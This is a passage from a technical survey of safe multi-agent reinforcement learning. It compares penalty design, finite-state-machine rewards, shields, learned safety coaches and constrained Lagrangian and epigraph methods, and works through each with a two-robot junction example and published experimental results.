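A potential can still help when the safe outcome is already an equilibrium but the team has trouble finding it. For example, *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* uses shaping to encourage teammates in a simulated football exercise to stay a minimum distance apart. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko later extended the guarantees to potentials that change during training, so a coach could revise its guidance as the team improves.

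### How large a penalty should be

Suppose the coach deducts w points for each collision at the junction. When B crosses, A earns 12 − w by crossing and 10 by waiting, so waiting is better only if w is more than 2. With a smaller penalty, the robots still do best by colliding.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. A penalty makes a safe policy better than an unsafe one only if

w > (extra task reward from the unsafe policy) / (extra violations it causes)

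At the junction, crossing together gains 2 points and always causes a collision, so the penalty must exceed 2. If it caused a collision only once in 100 attempts, the penalty would have to exceed 200. Rarer accidents therefore need much larger penalties, but designers often don't know in advance how rare an accident will be. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the weight on a cost as the price of violating a constraint. Some methods adjust this weight during training, so the designer doesn't have to choose it.

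Exceeding the threshold is not always enough, because the robots must also settle on which one waits. If A crosses with probability p and B with probability q, the expected reward after penalties is 10p + 10q − (8 + w)pq. Suppose both robots run the same policy, as teams of identical robots sometimes do, and have no signal that tells them apart. For penalties above 2, their expected reward is then highest when each crosses with probability 10/(8 + w).

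| Penalty w | Chance that each robot crosses | Collisions per 100 meetings | Average task reward, before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 100% | 100 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 91% | 83 | 11.6 |
| 12 | 50% | 25 | 8.0 |
| 92 | 10% | 1 | 1.9 |

When the robots share a policy, a larger penalty reduces collisions only by making them wait more. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they raised the penalty on their grid maps.

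Robots with separate policies can do better. Once A crosses slightly more often than B, B has more reason to wait, which makes crossing safer for A. With any penalty above 2, small differences can grow until one robot always crosses and the other always waits. The team then has no collisions and earns 10 points per meeting.

The robots can still collide many times during training before they reach that point. If both start by crossing half the time, the gradient for each is 6 − w/2, where w is the penalty. With a penalty of 3, the gradient is 4.5, so both robots initially learn to cross more often and collisions rise above the original 25 per 100. With a penalty above 12, both start by crossing less often, although no penalty can prevent the first collision.

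### Turning factory rules into rewards

Ritz and colleagues tested penalties in a simulated factory, a five-by-five grid of machines where each agent carries one item. The agent has to take the item to the right machines for four tasks and then leave through the exit. Most grid cells have room for only one agent, so up to eight agents compete for paths and machines.

The researchers wrote the specification as a set of rewards and deductions. Agents earned 1 point for each finished task and lost 0.1 for each step, 0.2 for using a machine, 0.1 for trying to leave the permitted paths, 0.4 for a collision, and 1 for moving during an emergency signal. The simulator already stopped agents from entering a full cell or leaving the paths, so trying to break those rules gained them nothing. The emergency rule was more like the junction, because agents could finish faster by ignoring the signal.

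Ritz and colleagues trained the agents with three algorithms and tracked violations during training. They ran each setting ten times for 5,000 episodes. Agents that learned only from task rewards and step costs usually completed their work, but they kept breaking the rules. When four agents learned independently, the full set of penalties notably reduced violations without increasing the number of steps they needed. Discouraging collisions took larger penalties than discouraging the other two minor violations.

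The full penalties also reduced violations among eight agents, but the agents took longer to finish under all three algorithms. Ritz and colleagues then introduced the penalties gradually, adding some only after 2,000 and 3,000 episodes, when the agents had learned the basic task. The independent learners committed nearly as few violations as under the full penalties and finished about as fast as agents trained without the penalties. The gradual schedule worked less well for the two algorithms that learned from a single team reward. One of them remained almost as slow as with all the penalties from the start.

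The timing of the penalties mattered most in the emergency test, which used six independent learners. With every penalty applied from the start, the agents learned to obey the signal but did not finish their work within the 50 steps allowed. When the researchers added the conflicting penalties halfway through training, the agents learned to do both. However, agents can then break the delayed rules without penalty early in training, which is acceptable in a simulator but would be a poor way to train machines in a working factory.

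Ritz and colleagues calculated the factory rewards as differences between potentials, as in potential-based shaping. But the agents had no separate task reward, so the shaping terms were the whole objective and there was no original goal for the theorem to preserve. In the emergency test, the researchers also removed discounting and gave the final state a potential of zero, to meet the theorem's conditions. Taken literally, this makes the rewards in every complete episode cancel to the same total, so no policy is better than any other. The theory therefore doesn't explain the good results in that test, which presumably depended on how the algorithm learned in practice.

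### Computing penalties with a finite-state machine

Some actions are dangerous only in certain circumstances, so a fixed penalty for each action would be wrong. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a finite-state machine to calculate the reward. The machine tracks violations as the automaton in a shield does, but it doesn't block any actions. The learner receives the ordinary task reward while it follows the rules, and a penalty instead after a violation.

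The experiments tested this on single learners. In a grid world based on Minecraft, one machine classes lava as unsafe until the learner has collected wood and visited a workbench, where it could make a bridge. Training starts with simple machines that forbid all contact with lava or with a hostile creature. Later machines allow contact after the right preparation, and the learner carries over what it has learned about danger.

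Over ten runs, learners trained this way earned about as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learners, with orders of magnitude fewer violations. Learners that started with the final, most complicated machine had more violations and never explored the most rewarding areas. In a second test, based on the shooting game Doom, the method again matched the reward of ordinary learning and had the fewest violations of the methods compared.

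The machine doesn't need a model of how the environment changes, but it does need labels, so something has to recognise lava, wood and workbenches. The learner's policy also takes the machine's current state as an input, so the machine has to keep running after training, even if only to track what the agent has done.

Omi and colleagues state a theorem about choosing a penalty. According to the theorem, if a safe policy exists, any penalty lower than the task reward ensures that the best policy is also the one most likely to stay safe. The proof treats the task reward as constant, which it rarely is, and the result can fail when the reward varies. Suppose an unsafe shortcut earns 100 points at once and then a penalty of −1 on every later step, while the safe route earns 0 throughout. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties add up to 9 points, so the shortcut is worth 91 and the best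 policy takes it, even though the penalty is lower than every task reward in the example.

The size of the penalty also mattered in Omi and colleagues' own Doom test, where a larger penalty significantly reduced violations during training, although the final policies earned the same expected reward.

### Penalising failures found in testing

A designer can also wait until a team has learned its task, search for situations where it fails, and add penalties only there. *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, 2023) does this in simulation, so the failures cause no real damage.

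The method begins with a team trained only to maximise its task reward. A search algorithm then varies the starting conditions, such as the agents' speeds and positions, to find those that bring the team closest to breaking a safety rule. The rules can apply to one agent, a pair or the whole team. When two robots carry a package, for example, one rule forbids them to collide and another forbids them to drop it.

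The next stage trains a temporary policy only on the failures, using the task reward plus a penalty for every rule the agents break. The penalties cover all the rules because correcting one failure can cause another. An agent that steps away from a fire might walk into its partner, so the temporary policy has to learn to wait for the partner to pass. The algorithm then adjusts the original policy towards the temporary policy's actions in the failed situations, but only where those actions lead to better results than expected.

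In some situations, the team cannot reach its goal safely. A second stage starts from the moment just before the violation and rewards the agents only for staying safe. The package carriers, for example, learned to stand still and keep their balance when going further would have been dangerous.

| Team | Failures found | Left after first stage | Left after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots carrying a package | 156 | 8 | 0 |
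| Three cars driving in a line | 96 | 5 | 0 |
| Robotic ant, with legs as separate agents | 185 | 32 | 10 |

The last ten failures began in states from which no action could keep the ant safe. For comparison, the researchers trained another policy from scratch with penalties for the same rules, but without their method of weighting them. This policy took the longest to train and corrected the fewest failures. These counts measure whether the policies learned from known failures, so they are weaker evidence about situations that the search missed. When Gangopadhyay and colleagues tested the package carriers with 200 more rounds of searching, they found no new failures.

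Gangopadhyay and colleagues also give a rule for setting the penalty. They prove, under their assumptions, that the policy becomes steadily safer if the penalty for a violation is larger than the reward earned at that step. At the junction, this would mean a penalty above 12. Anything above 2 makes the safe outcome best, because a robot that waits while the other crosses earns 10. The rule is stricter because it assumes that the alternative to a collision is earning nothing.

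### Keeping extra rewards separate from the goal

A common objection to reward shaping is that a team might learn to collect the extra rewards at the expense of its real task. Potential-based shaping avoids this only because it cannot change the goal.

Another solution, from *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025), is to have each agent learn a separate policy for every reward, including the true reward. A controller, trained only on the true reward, chooses which policy acts at each step. All the policies learn from the experience any of them collects, so a policy trained on an extra reward can discover useful behaviour without changing the team's goal.

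The researchers tested this with three learning agents in a StarCraft battle. The true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, which is hard to learn from because early wins are rare. An extra reward for damaging the enemy gave more frequent feedback but did not reward the agents for surviving. Agents that learned from the damage reward, alone or added to the true reward, won about half their battles. With the controller, the team won close to 100%. An earlier method, which gives each agent two policies and limits how far they can differ, did equally well.

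This answers the objection for extra rewards that only help a team learn its task, but a safety penalty is meant to change the goal. At the junction, one policy could learn from the task reward and another from a reward that penalises collisions. If the true reward still gave 12 for a collision, the controller would learn to choose the policy that crosses, and the robots would collide as before. Yang and colleagues' method could help only after the designer had put the collision penalty into the true reward. Small deductions for near misses could then teach the robots to keep their distance, and if those deductions stopped them from crossing at all, the controller could switch to another policy.

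## The case for a coach that learns when to step in

In action advising, a teacher suggests actions to a learner at selected moments, usually with a limit on how much advice it may give. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that give advice when the learner is uncertain, or when the situation is new or resembles a known danger. A safety coach must also choose when to step in.

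The designer of a fixed shield has to decide before training how cautious it should be. A wide safety margin prevents more accidents, but it also interrupts many harmless actions, and each interruption deprives the learner of some experience. The right margin also depends on the learner, since a skilled driver can safely pass closer to a wall than a beginner. *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz, 2024) argues that shields limit exploration because they prioritize avoiding collisions and account for only a short time ahead. A coach with its own objective could learn which interventions prevent the most harm and otherwise leave the learner alone.

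### Two agents with separate goals

*DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023) treats coaching as a game between two agents that share control of one machine. A Task Agent tries to earn the task reward, and a Safety Agent tries to prevent harm. At each step, both agents propose an action, and the Safety Agent's switching policy uses both proposals to choose which one the machine carries out.

If âₜ is the action carried out at step t, the Task Agent maximises

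E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, âₜ)]

where R is the task reward. The Safety Agent maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (−L(sₜ, âₜ) − c·gₜ)]

where L is the cost of any violation, gₜ is 1 if the Safety Agent takes over and 0 otherwise, and c is a fixed charge for each intervention. Without this charge, the Safety Agent would lose nothing by controlling the machine all the time.

The charge leads to a simple rule for when to take over. Let V(s) be the best total the Safety Agent can expect from state s onwards. If the Task Agent proposes action a and the Safety Agent proposes action b, the Safety Agent's two options are worth

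leave the Task Agent alone: −L(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

take over: −L(s, b) − c + γE[V(s′)]

where s′ is the state that follows the chosen action. The Safety Agent takes over when that option is worth at least as much as the other. Because V includes later steps, an early intervention can be worthwhile if it avoids a violation, or several more interventions, further on.

Suppose a coach at the junction controls only robot A and can't see what B is about to do. Stopping A prevents a collision with probability q, the chance that B crosses, so the coach should intervene if q is at least the charge c. If c is 0.2 and B crosses half the time, the coach stops A. If B crosses one time in ten, the coach lets A go, and one in ten of those meetings ends in a collision. The charge therefore sets how much risk the coach tolerates, and a designer still has to choose it. Mguni and colleagues used charges of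 5, 0.5 and 0.1 in their three main tasks.

The Task Agent receives the reward for whichever action the machine carries out and receives no penalty when the Safety Agent overrides it. The Task Agent's objective therefore doesn't discourage it from proposing dangerous actions, so the Safety Agent stays in place after training.

### What the proofs and tests cover

Mguni and colleagues prove that the Safety Agent can find its best strategy by repeatedly recalculating V(s) as the larger of its two options. Each round multiplies the remaining error by γ or less, so if γ is 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce the error to 1% of its original size. They also prove that a form of Q-learning reaches the same solution from experience. A version that approximates the values with a weighted sum of fixed functions also converges, and its error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error possible with those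 functions, or about seven times if γ is 0.99.

The first two results assume that the Task Agent's policy doesn't change, so they apply better to a coach added to a finished policy than to one that trains alongside a learner. The working system also differs from the theory in that the researchers trained the switching policy as a separate network with a standard algorithm, because comparing the two options while still learning their values made training unstable.

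The DESTA experiments used one task learner and kept the Safety Agent active during both training and evaluation. In a route-finding task on a one-way network, each step subtracted 5 points and reaching the goal added 100. Each stop in an unsafe zone had a 50% chance of incurring a cost of 100. The shortest route went through the zone, and the best safe route earned 70 points. DESTA learned the safe route faster than any of six competing methods, which tended to go through the zone. The Safety Agent also worked with ready-made Task Agents, including a standard shortest-path algorithm and a policy trained only on the task reward.

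In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad, and drifting too far to either side counted as a violation. DESTA earned the highest score and had the fewest violations throughout training. It also had the fewest violations in Frozen Lake, a grid with dangerous cells, where the reward for reaching the goal appeared only 70% of the time. The Safety Agent learned to intervene there on the first move, because one of two equally rewarding directions led into danger.

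The Safety Agent needs no model of the environment or list of unsafe states, which Mguni and colleagues count as an advantage. But unlike a shield, it can't prevent the first accident, because it has to learn what is dangerous from violations.

### An instructor that learns from one student to the next

The automatic instructor in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta et al., 2020) starts with more knowledge. Its designers give it a set of ways to rescue a student, and it learns the order in which to use them.

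Each type of intervention has a set of trigger states and a reset rule. When the student enters a trigger state, such as the ground beside a ditch, the instructor moves it to a safe state. The student maximises its task reward while keeping its expected number of violations per episode at or below κᵢ and its expected number of visits to trigger states at or below τᵢ. The learning algorithm penalises the student for exceeding either limit, so that it doesn't come to rely on rescues.

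The paper's proposition on eventual safety concerns what happens without the instructor. If the real task allows κ expected violations per episode and

τᵢ + κᵢ ≤ κ

then any policy that meets the instructor's limits is also safe enough on its own. Until the first rescue, training is identical to the real task. Without the instructor, an episode can therefore go wrong only if the student would have needed a rescue or would have had an accident that the instructor couldn't prevent. If rescues happen in at most 3 of every 100 episodes and other accidents in at most 1, the student alone will have accidents in at most 4.

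The proposition on safety during learning requires that the trigger states include every unsafe state, and that no single action can take the student from outside the trigger states into an unsafe one. The student then can't reach an unsafe state, such as a ditch, without first triggering a rescue, however badly it behaves.

Any intervention that meets this condition keeps the student safe, but some make it hard to learn the task. The instructor therefore follows a plan of up to K interventions and moves to the next when the student's average reward is high enough and its violation rate is low enough. 3K + 1 numbers define the plan. Bayesian optimisation, a search method, uses each student's reward at the end of training to choose promising numbers for the next student.

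Turchetta and colleagues tested this on a harder version of Frozen Lake, in which students sometimes slipped sideways. A "soft" reset put a student back one step, and a "hard" reset sent it back to the start. Students trained only with hard resets explored too little to find the goal. Those trained only with soft resets found it but stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes in a way the real task didn't allow. After 30 students, the instructor had learned to start with soft resets, then switch to hard ones.

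In Lunar Lander, the instructor learned to start with a "narrow" intervention and later switch to a "wide" one. The narrow intervention made exploration easier but kept students out of much of the space. The table gives averages for ten students per plan, tested without the instructor.

| Training plan | Successful landings | Failures at the final test | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
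| Learned order | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Narrow only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| No instructor | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

The instructor prevented nearly all the failures during training but led to slightly more failures afterwards. The same plan also worked for students with noisy sensors, which averaged about 3 training failures with the instructor and 1,652 without one. A designer could therefore learn a plan in simulation and use it to train a physical robot.

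This instructor adapts less than DESTA's Safety Agent. It chooses which intervention to use at each stage of training, but the designers decide in advance which states trigger a rescue.

### A guardian that compares the learner with an expert

A coach with an expert to consult can avoid both a list of trigger states and a long series of accidents. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) give a learning driver a guardian made up of an expert policy and a switch. The switch calculates E(a|s), the likelihood that the expert would take the learner's proposed action a in state s. If E(a|s) is at least a threshold η, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the expert takes over, and the learner trains on what the expert did.

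The guarantee rests on the fact that the guardian accepts only actions the expert might plausibly take. If many of those were unsafe, the expert itself would often fail. Peng and colleagues assume that the expert's chance of an unsafe action at any step is at most ε, and prove that the expected discounted number of failures during training is at most

ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

where K measures the largest range of actions that the guardian accepts in any state. A better expert or a stricter threshold lowers the bound. It is loose, though. Suppose an expert fails once in 10,000 steps, γ is 0.99, η is 0.05 and K is 1. The bound is then 1.2 failures, 120 times the corresponding limit for the expert driving alone. The formula is more useful for showing what training safety depends on than for predicting the number of crashes.

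A learner with a guardian can also earn a high reward by driving so badly that the expert has to take over all the time. Peng and colleagues prevent this by limiting the expected number of interventions per episode and penalising the learner when it exceeds the limit. The penalty depends on the current excess, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing. When they removed the limit, the learner drove straight towards the edge of the road and never completed a route in testing.

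The experiments used one learner in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic and obstacles. The learner trained with the guardian on 100 scenes, for the equivalent of about 11 hours of driving, then drove without it in tests on 50 new scenes. Collisions during training were close to zero. In the tests, the learner completed 85% of its routes with 0.56 collisions per episode, while the expert completed 86% with 1.26. A learner trained with the same underlying algorithm and a constrained objective, but no guardian, completed 65% with 2.21.

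When Peng and colleagues replaced the switch with a fixed rule that intervened whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the road's edge, the learner's success rate fell to 57% and its collisions rose to 0.91 per episode. They explain that it is hard to write rules that cover every dangerous situation.

However, this guardian doesn't learn when to step in. Its threshold is fixed, and its judgement comes from an expert that the researchers first had to train at length by reinforcement learning in simulation, where the expert did its own unsafe exploration. Less capable experts, which completed only 60% or 30% of their routes, led to more collisions during training and worse learners. In a small trial on one map, a learner with a human guardian instead reached 90% success after 15,000 steps, while the constrained learner needed 185,000 to do about as well.

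### A shield with adjustable weights

A learning coach can also control a shield's settings while the shield chooses the actions. Dawood and colleagues built a dynamic shield of this kind for a single navigating robot. It plans commands much like the fixed filter in the formation experiments, with a penalty of ωᵢ/dᵢ for being near obstacle i, where dᵢ is the distance to the obstacle and ωᵢ is a weight. An engineer chooses the weights in a fixed filter, but here a "supervisor agent" trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the obstacle weights as the robot moves, along with the weight on matching the learner's action. The supervisor can let the learner's command through almost unchanged in an open space and make the shield more cautious near a wall.

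The supervisor learns to avoid collisions and stay close to the learner's actions, but receives no information about the robot's goal. Dawood and colleagues argue that this simplifies its task, so it needs less exploration and causes fewer collisions while learning. They report that robots with the dynamic shield reached more goals than those with classic shields and collided less than those trained with constrained objectives.

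The shield uses weighted penalties rather than a hard limit on distance, so the wrong weights can let the robot get too close to an obstacle. Dawood and colleagues chose penalties because hard limits around several obstacles often leave the calculation with no solution.

### Teachers that withdraw and learners that ask for help

Two methods from 2026 address the worry that a learner will come to depend on its coach. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one simulated car to change lanes on a motorway. The teacher is a policy that has already learned basic driving in a simpler setting. It takes over for the rest of an episode once the safety cost exceeds a threshold τ.

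The cost measures how closely the car is following or leading another vehicle. It is zero if the gap is at least 1.2 seconds of travel and rises towards 1 as the gap closes. At 20 metres per second, a gap of 12 metres gives a cost of 0.5. After each round of training, the threshold changes according to

τ_new = τ + κ(r* − r)

where r is the recent share of steps under the teacher's control, r* is a target share and κ is a step size, here 0.5. The algorithm also keeps τ between zero and a set maximum. If the target is 5% and the teacher has recently controlled 3% of steps, the threshold rises by 0.01, so the student can take slightly more risk before the teacher steps in. If the teacher has controlled 25%, the threshold falls by 0.1.

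Under this rule, the threshold can keep rising even if the student's driving hasn't improved, because a higher threshold makes the teacher intervene less often, and fewer interventions raise the threshold again. In a badly tuned system, the teacher could keep withdrawing from a student that still needs it, although the maximum threshold limits how far this can go.

The student also loses reward for actions that the teacher would be unlikely to take, and the deduction is larger when the student is exceeding its safety limit. The algorithm gives less weight to the teacher's actions when they are unlikely under the student's current policy.

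In medium traffic, the untrained student crashed in 75% of test episodes and the teacher in 1%. The final student also crashed in 1%, but it earned 47.3 points compared with the teacher's 30.4. Replacing the adaptive threshold with a fixed intervention setting raised the crash rate to 6%. When Huang and colleagues replayed recorded motorway traffic around the car, the final student crashed in 9% of episodes, while a student trained with Peng and colleagues' guardian method crashed in 11%. The adaptive teacher's advantage was small on this test, the most realistic one. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the reward earned during training can differ from the teacher's, but they don't claim that the student will always meet its safety limit.

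In the other 2026 method, from Abouelazm and colleagues, the learner requests help when it is uncertain. Its network makes several separate predictions of future reward. Disagreement among them suggests the situation is unfamiliar, and a wide spread in the worst predicted outcomes suggests the chosen action is risky. If either measure is high compared with its recent values, the learner follows an expert for several steps. A cooldown period then blocks further requests, and a budget limits the total amount of advice.

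The researchers trained one learner to cross junctions without traffic lights in CARLA, another driving simulator. They tested it on new junctions without the expert.

| Training | Success, fairly dense traffic | Success, densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Advice for 1 step at a time, 50% budget | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Advice for 5 steps at a time, 50% budget | 73.5% | 60.7% |
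| Advice for 5 steps at a time, 75% budget | 64.2% | 47.1% |

Single-step advice helped little, perhaps because it never showed the learner a complete manoeuvre, and too much advice was worse than none. The best setting gained about 5 to 7 percentage points, which is similar to the variation between runs. Even with that setting, the car failed in more than a quarter of its attempts in the easier traffic. These figures were measured after training, so they don't show how many collisions the advice prevented while the car was learning.

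Uncertainty is an imperfect sign of danger. If robot B always crosses the junction, robot A can confidently predict that crossing will earn 12 points, so it has no reason to request help even though it is about to collide. The method can detect harm only if the reward accounts for it.

### What changes with several learners

Each of these six methods had only one task learner in its experiments. DESTA has two agents, but only one of them does the task, and the automatic instructor teaches its students one at a time. Two of the adaptive coaches described earlier did work with teams, but the drone scheduler only chose exercises, and the StarCraft coach wasn't meant to prevent harm.

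With several learners, the coach has to choose whom to correct as well as when. Suppose a DESTA-style Safety Agent sees both robots propose to cross. It receives a penalty of 1 for the collision if it does nothing, and a penalty of c if it stops either robot. If the penalty for stepping in applies once per step, stopping both robots also incurs only c. The Safety Agent's objective doesn't include the task reward, so stopping one robot, which earns the team 10 points, scores the same as stopping both, which earns nothing. A penalty of c for each robot stopped would make stopping one better than stopping both, but stopping A would still score the same as stopping B.

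Like a shield, the coach could break the tie by always stopping B and deducting a point from B. If it instead stops one of them at random, each loses half a point on average when both propose to cross. Both then have the same reason to give way, so the coach hasn't settled which of them should.

Non-stationarity affects the coach as well as the learners. The first two convergence results for DESTA assume a single, unchanging Task Agent. But in a team, every learner's policy may be changing at once, and the Safety Agent may detect a new danger only through new collisions.

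Some of the designs would need more than retraining to work with teams. A guardian that compared each robot with an expert separately could approve two crossings that are safe alone but not together, so it would have to judge the joint action. An instructor that moved one robot back a step would first have to check that no teammate had moved into the space. Its trigger states would also have to cover dangerous combinations of positions, and learning a good order of interventions from 30 students would require training 30 teams.

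A teacher that sets its threshold from the team's average could overlook a dangerous learner. Suppose it has a target intervention rate of 5% and supervises ten learners. It controls one of them 30% of the time and never needs to correct the other nine. The average is only 3%, so Huang and colleagues' rule would raise the threshold for everyone, including the learner that still needs close supervision. A separate threshold for each learner would avoid this, but when two robots nearly collide, the teacher would still have to decide which robot's intervention rate should go up.

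## The case for building safety into the agents instead

If the training objective for robots A and B rewards progress and limits collisions, they can learn the trade-off themselves, and nothing has to check their commands when they act. This is the strongest argument against a separate coach. A shield needs a model of the robots, takes computing time at every step and adds a part that can fail. Agents can also come to depend on it, as one team did on its filter in Gadipudi and colleagues' work.

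A coach can also interfere with the task. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy may no longer serve its original objective once a shield modifies its actions, which can lead to deadlocks or poor cooperation. Agents that learn the task and the safety rule together can plan around each other from the start.

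### A budget for harm

A constrained objective has the form

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected reward of the team's policies π, J_c is their expected cost and d is the budget. The designer no longer has to decide how many points a collision is worth, only how many collisions are tolerable.

The Lagrangian method turns this into a single score by adding a multiplier, λ, which is never negative:

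max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

If a policy exceeds the budget, raising λ lowers its score without limit, so that policy can't be the solution. If a policy stays below the budget, its lowest score comes at λ = 0 and equals its full reward. Training alternates between improving the policies for the current λ and updating λ itself:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

where η is the step size. The multiplier acts like the collision penalty w, except that the algorithm adjusts it.

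Suppose the budget at the junction is 0.05 collisions per episode. The expected reward is still 10p + 10q − 8pq, where p and q are the chances that A and B cross, and the expected cost is pq. The best policies within the budget have one robot always crossing and the other crossing 5% of the time, which earns 10 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 10.1. Policies that never cause a collision earn at most 10. Each collision adds 2 points to the team's reward, so the best policies use the whole budget, and about 5 in every 100 episodes end in a collision.

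The matching multiplier λ is 2, which is also the fixed penalty at which B switches from crossing to waiting when A always crosses. At exactly 2, B does equally well by crossing or waiting, so it has no incentive to stay at 5%. During training, λ can therefore oscillate around 2, and B's behaviour can oscillate with it, so the team meets its budget only on average.

The multiplier also adjusts slowly. Suppose η is 0.1, λ starts at 0 and the robots have already learned to collide in every episode. Each update then adds 0.095, so λ passes 2 after 22 updates. If the robots then stop colliding altogether, λ falls by only 0.005 per update.

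*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) found that simulated agents use up their budgets too. Two agents were trained to reach their goals past two obstacles, with a budget of either 1 or 6 collisions per agent in each 100-step episode. Both times, the average number of collisions during training settled close to the budget. A designer who can't accept any collisions therefore shouldn't set a small positive budget and expect the agents to stay well below it.

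### Is the multiplier a coach?

The multiplier arguably meets the definition of a safety coach, because it is separate from the learners' policies and steers training by changing the reward they learn from. Researchers who use a multiplier in place of a coach may therefore still be using a very simple coach.

It is simple because it responds only to the cost averaged over recent episodes. It can't identify the action that caused a crash or prevent the next crash. After training, the policies run without it. The disagreement is about whether agents need a component with its own information about danger, or one that keeps running while they act.

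### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced the two algorithms that later methods in this debate start from. All agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and budgets. The agents update their policies one at a time, in random order, and each accounts for the changes that earlier agents have made.

The theory behind both algorithms limits how much an update can raise agent i's expected cost:

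new cost ≤ old cost + Lᵢ + ν(D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ)

Here Lᵢ is the predicted effect of agent i's own change of policy, and each D measures how far one agent's policy has moved in the state where it moved most. The factor ν is 4γM/(1 − γ)², where M is the most that a single action can change the agent's expected future cost compared with its usual behaviour. If the agents keep the right-hand side within every budget, the true costs stay within budget too. Gu and colleagues prove that when a team follows this procedure, no update lowers its reward or takes it over a budget.

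The proof assumes that the team starts within its budgets. It also assumes exact knowledge of how every action in every state affects future reward and cost. Even then, it permits only tiny updates. If γ is 0.99 and M is 1, ν is 39,600. A team with 0.05 of its budget to spare, and no predicted change in cost, could move its policies by a total of only about 0.0000013.

MACPO, the first algorithm, relaxes these requirements so that training can make progress. It limits the average change over sampled states and uses linear approximations to estimate the effects on reward and cost. It then tries shorter and shorter steps until the sampled data show a better reward within the cost limit. If the result breaks the cost limit, a recovery step lowers the cost and ignores the reward. That step handles one cost limit per agent. Du and colleagues extended it to several by giving more weight to the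 limits an agent exceeds by more, and no weight to those it meets.

MAPPO-Lagrangian is simpler. It gives each agent a multiplier, λ, for each of its costs and subtracts λ times an action's estimated harm from the action's estimated benefit. Neither practical algorithm keeps the full guarantee, because both work from estimates and samples.

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose joints belonged to different agents, such as an ant that had to run without hitting walls. No separate coach was present in training or testing. Over five runs per task, both algorithms brought the penalties for unsafe behavior close to zero, while three algorithms without constraints kept violating the limits. Some teams began with unsafe policies, which the proof didn't cover, and did some harm before they learned to stay within the limits. Safety also meant giving up some reward, since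 neither algorithm earned more on any task than HAPPO, the best of the unconstrained ones.

The multiplier can need as much careful tuning as a fixed penalty. Zhang and colleagues report that the official code for MAPPO-Lagrangian updates λ with a step size of 0.0000001, so its starting value largely determines its value throughout training, making it almost a fixed penalty. When they raised the step size to 0.003, the method gave the worst results of any they compared on navigation tasks with three agents.

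### One budget for the whole team

In MACPO, an agent's cost at each step depends on the state and on its own action. A collision at the junction depends on both robots' actions, so its cost doesn't fit this form directly. A designer could assign the cost one step later, when the state records the crash, but neither robot's cost would then reflect that the two actions were dangerous only in combination.

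*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) has the team share a budget and a multiplier. The shared cost can depend on the joint action, so it can count a collision as soon as it happens. But the network that estimates this cost needs every agent's observations and actions, which makes it harder to scale to large teams.

The E2C method also addresses the loss of exploration that budgets can cause. In simulated games with three cooperating agents and one opponent, some agents with ordinary constrained training learned early to stay still, so they avoided collisions but failed at the task.

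E2C rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar observations. An agent that has seen the same observation n times in an episode receives a bonus of 1/n. Where observations rarely repeat exactly, the bonus is log(D + 1), where D is the distance to one of the nearest earlier observations. Rewarding randomness in the agents' choices is more common, but random actions also cause accidents. In a test with six simulated rovers and a tight cost limit, agents trained that way did worst, and their multipliers kept growing because they never met the limit. Agents with no exploration bonus had slightly lower costs than E2C's but completed much less of the task.

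In larger tests, teams of 6, 8 and 10 rovers had to gather at points of interest, with three or four rovers observing each point at once. E2C earned about as much reward as training without constraints and roughly halved the cost. Shared budgets did better than separate ones as the teams grew, although the two were about equal in two of the three games with an opponent. Many collisions still remained, and the team budgets in the rover tests ranged from 20 to 75. These results are good evidence that a team can learn to cooperate under a budget, but they don't show that such teams can avoid harm altogether.

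### When no collision is acceptable

A designer could set the budget to zero, but then the multiplier can never fall, because the update becomes λ ← λ + ηJ_c and J_c is never negative. Every collision in training raises λ permanently, including those from early mistakes the agents have since corrected. As λ grows, each further violation changes the policies more, which makes training unstable.

Def-MARL, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, replaces the multiplier with a target. Written in terms of reward, the problem is

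maximise z subject to min over π of max{h(π), z − J(π)} ≤ 0

where z is the reward target and h(π) is the worst violation at any step, which is positive if the team is ever unsafe. The larger of the two terms can be zero or less only if the team stays safe and reaches its target. This is called the epigraph form of the problem.

At the junction, 10 is the highest target the agents can reach without collisions. With a budget of 0.05, the Lagrangian method gained an extra 0.1 points by allowing 5 collisions per 100 episodes, a trade that this form doesn't permit.

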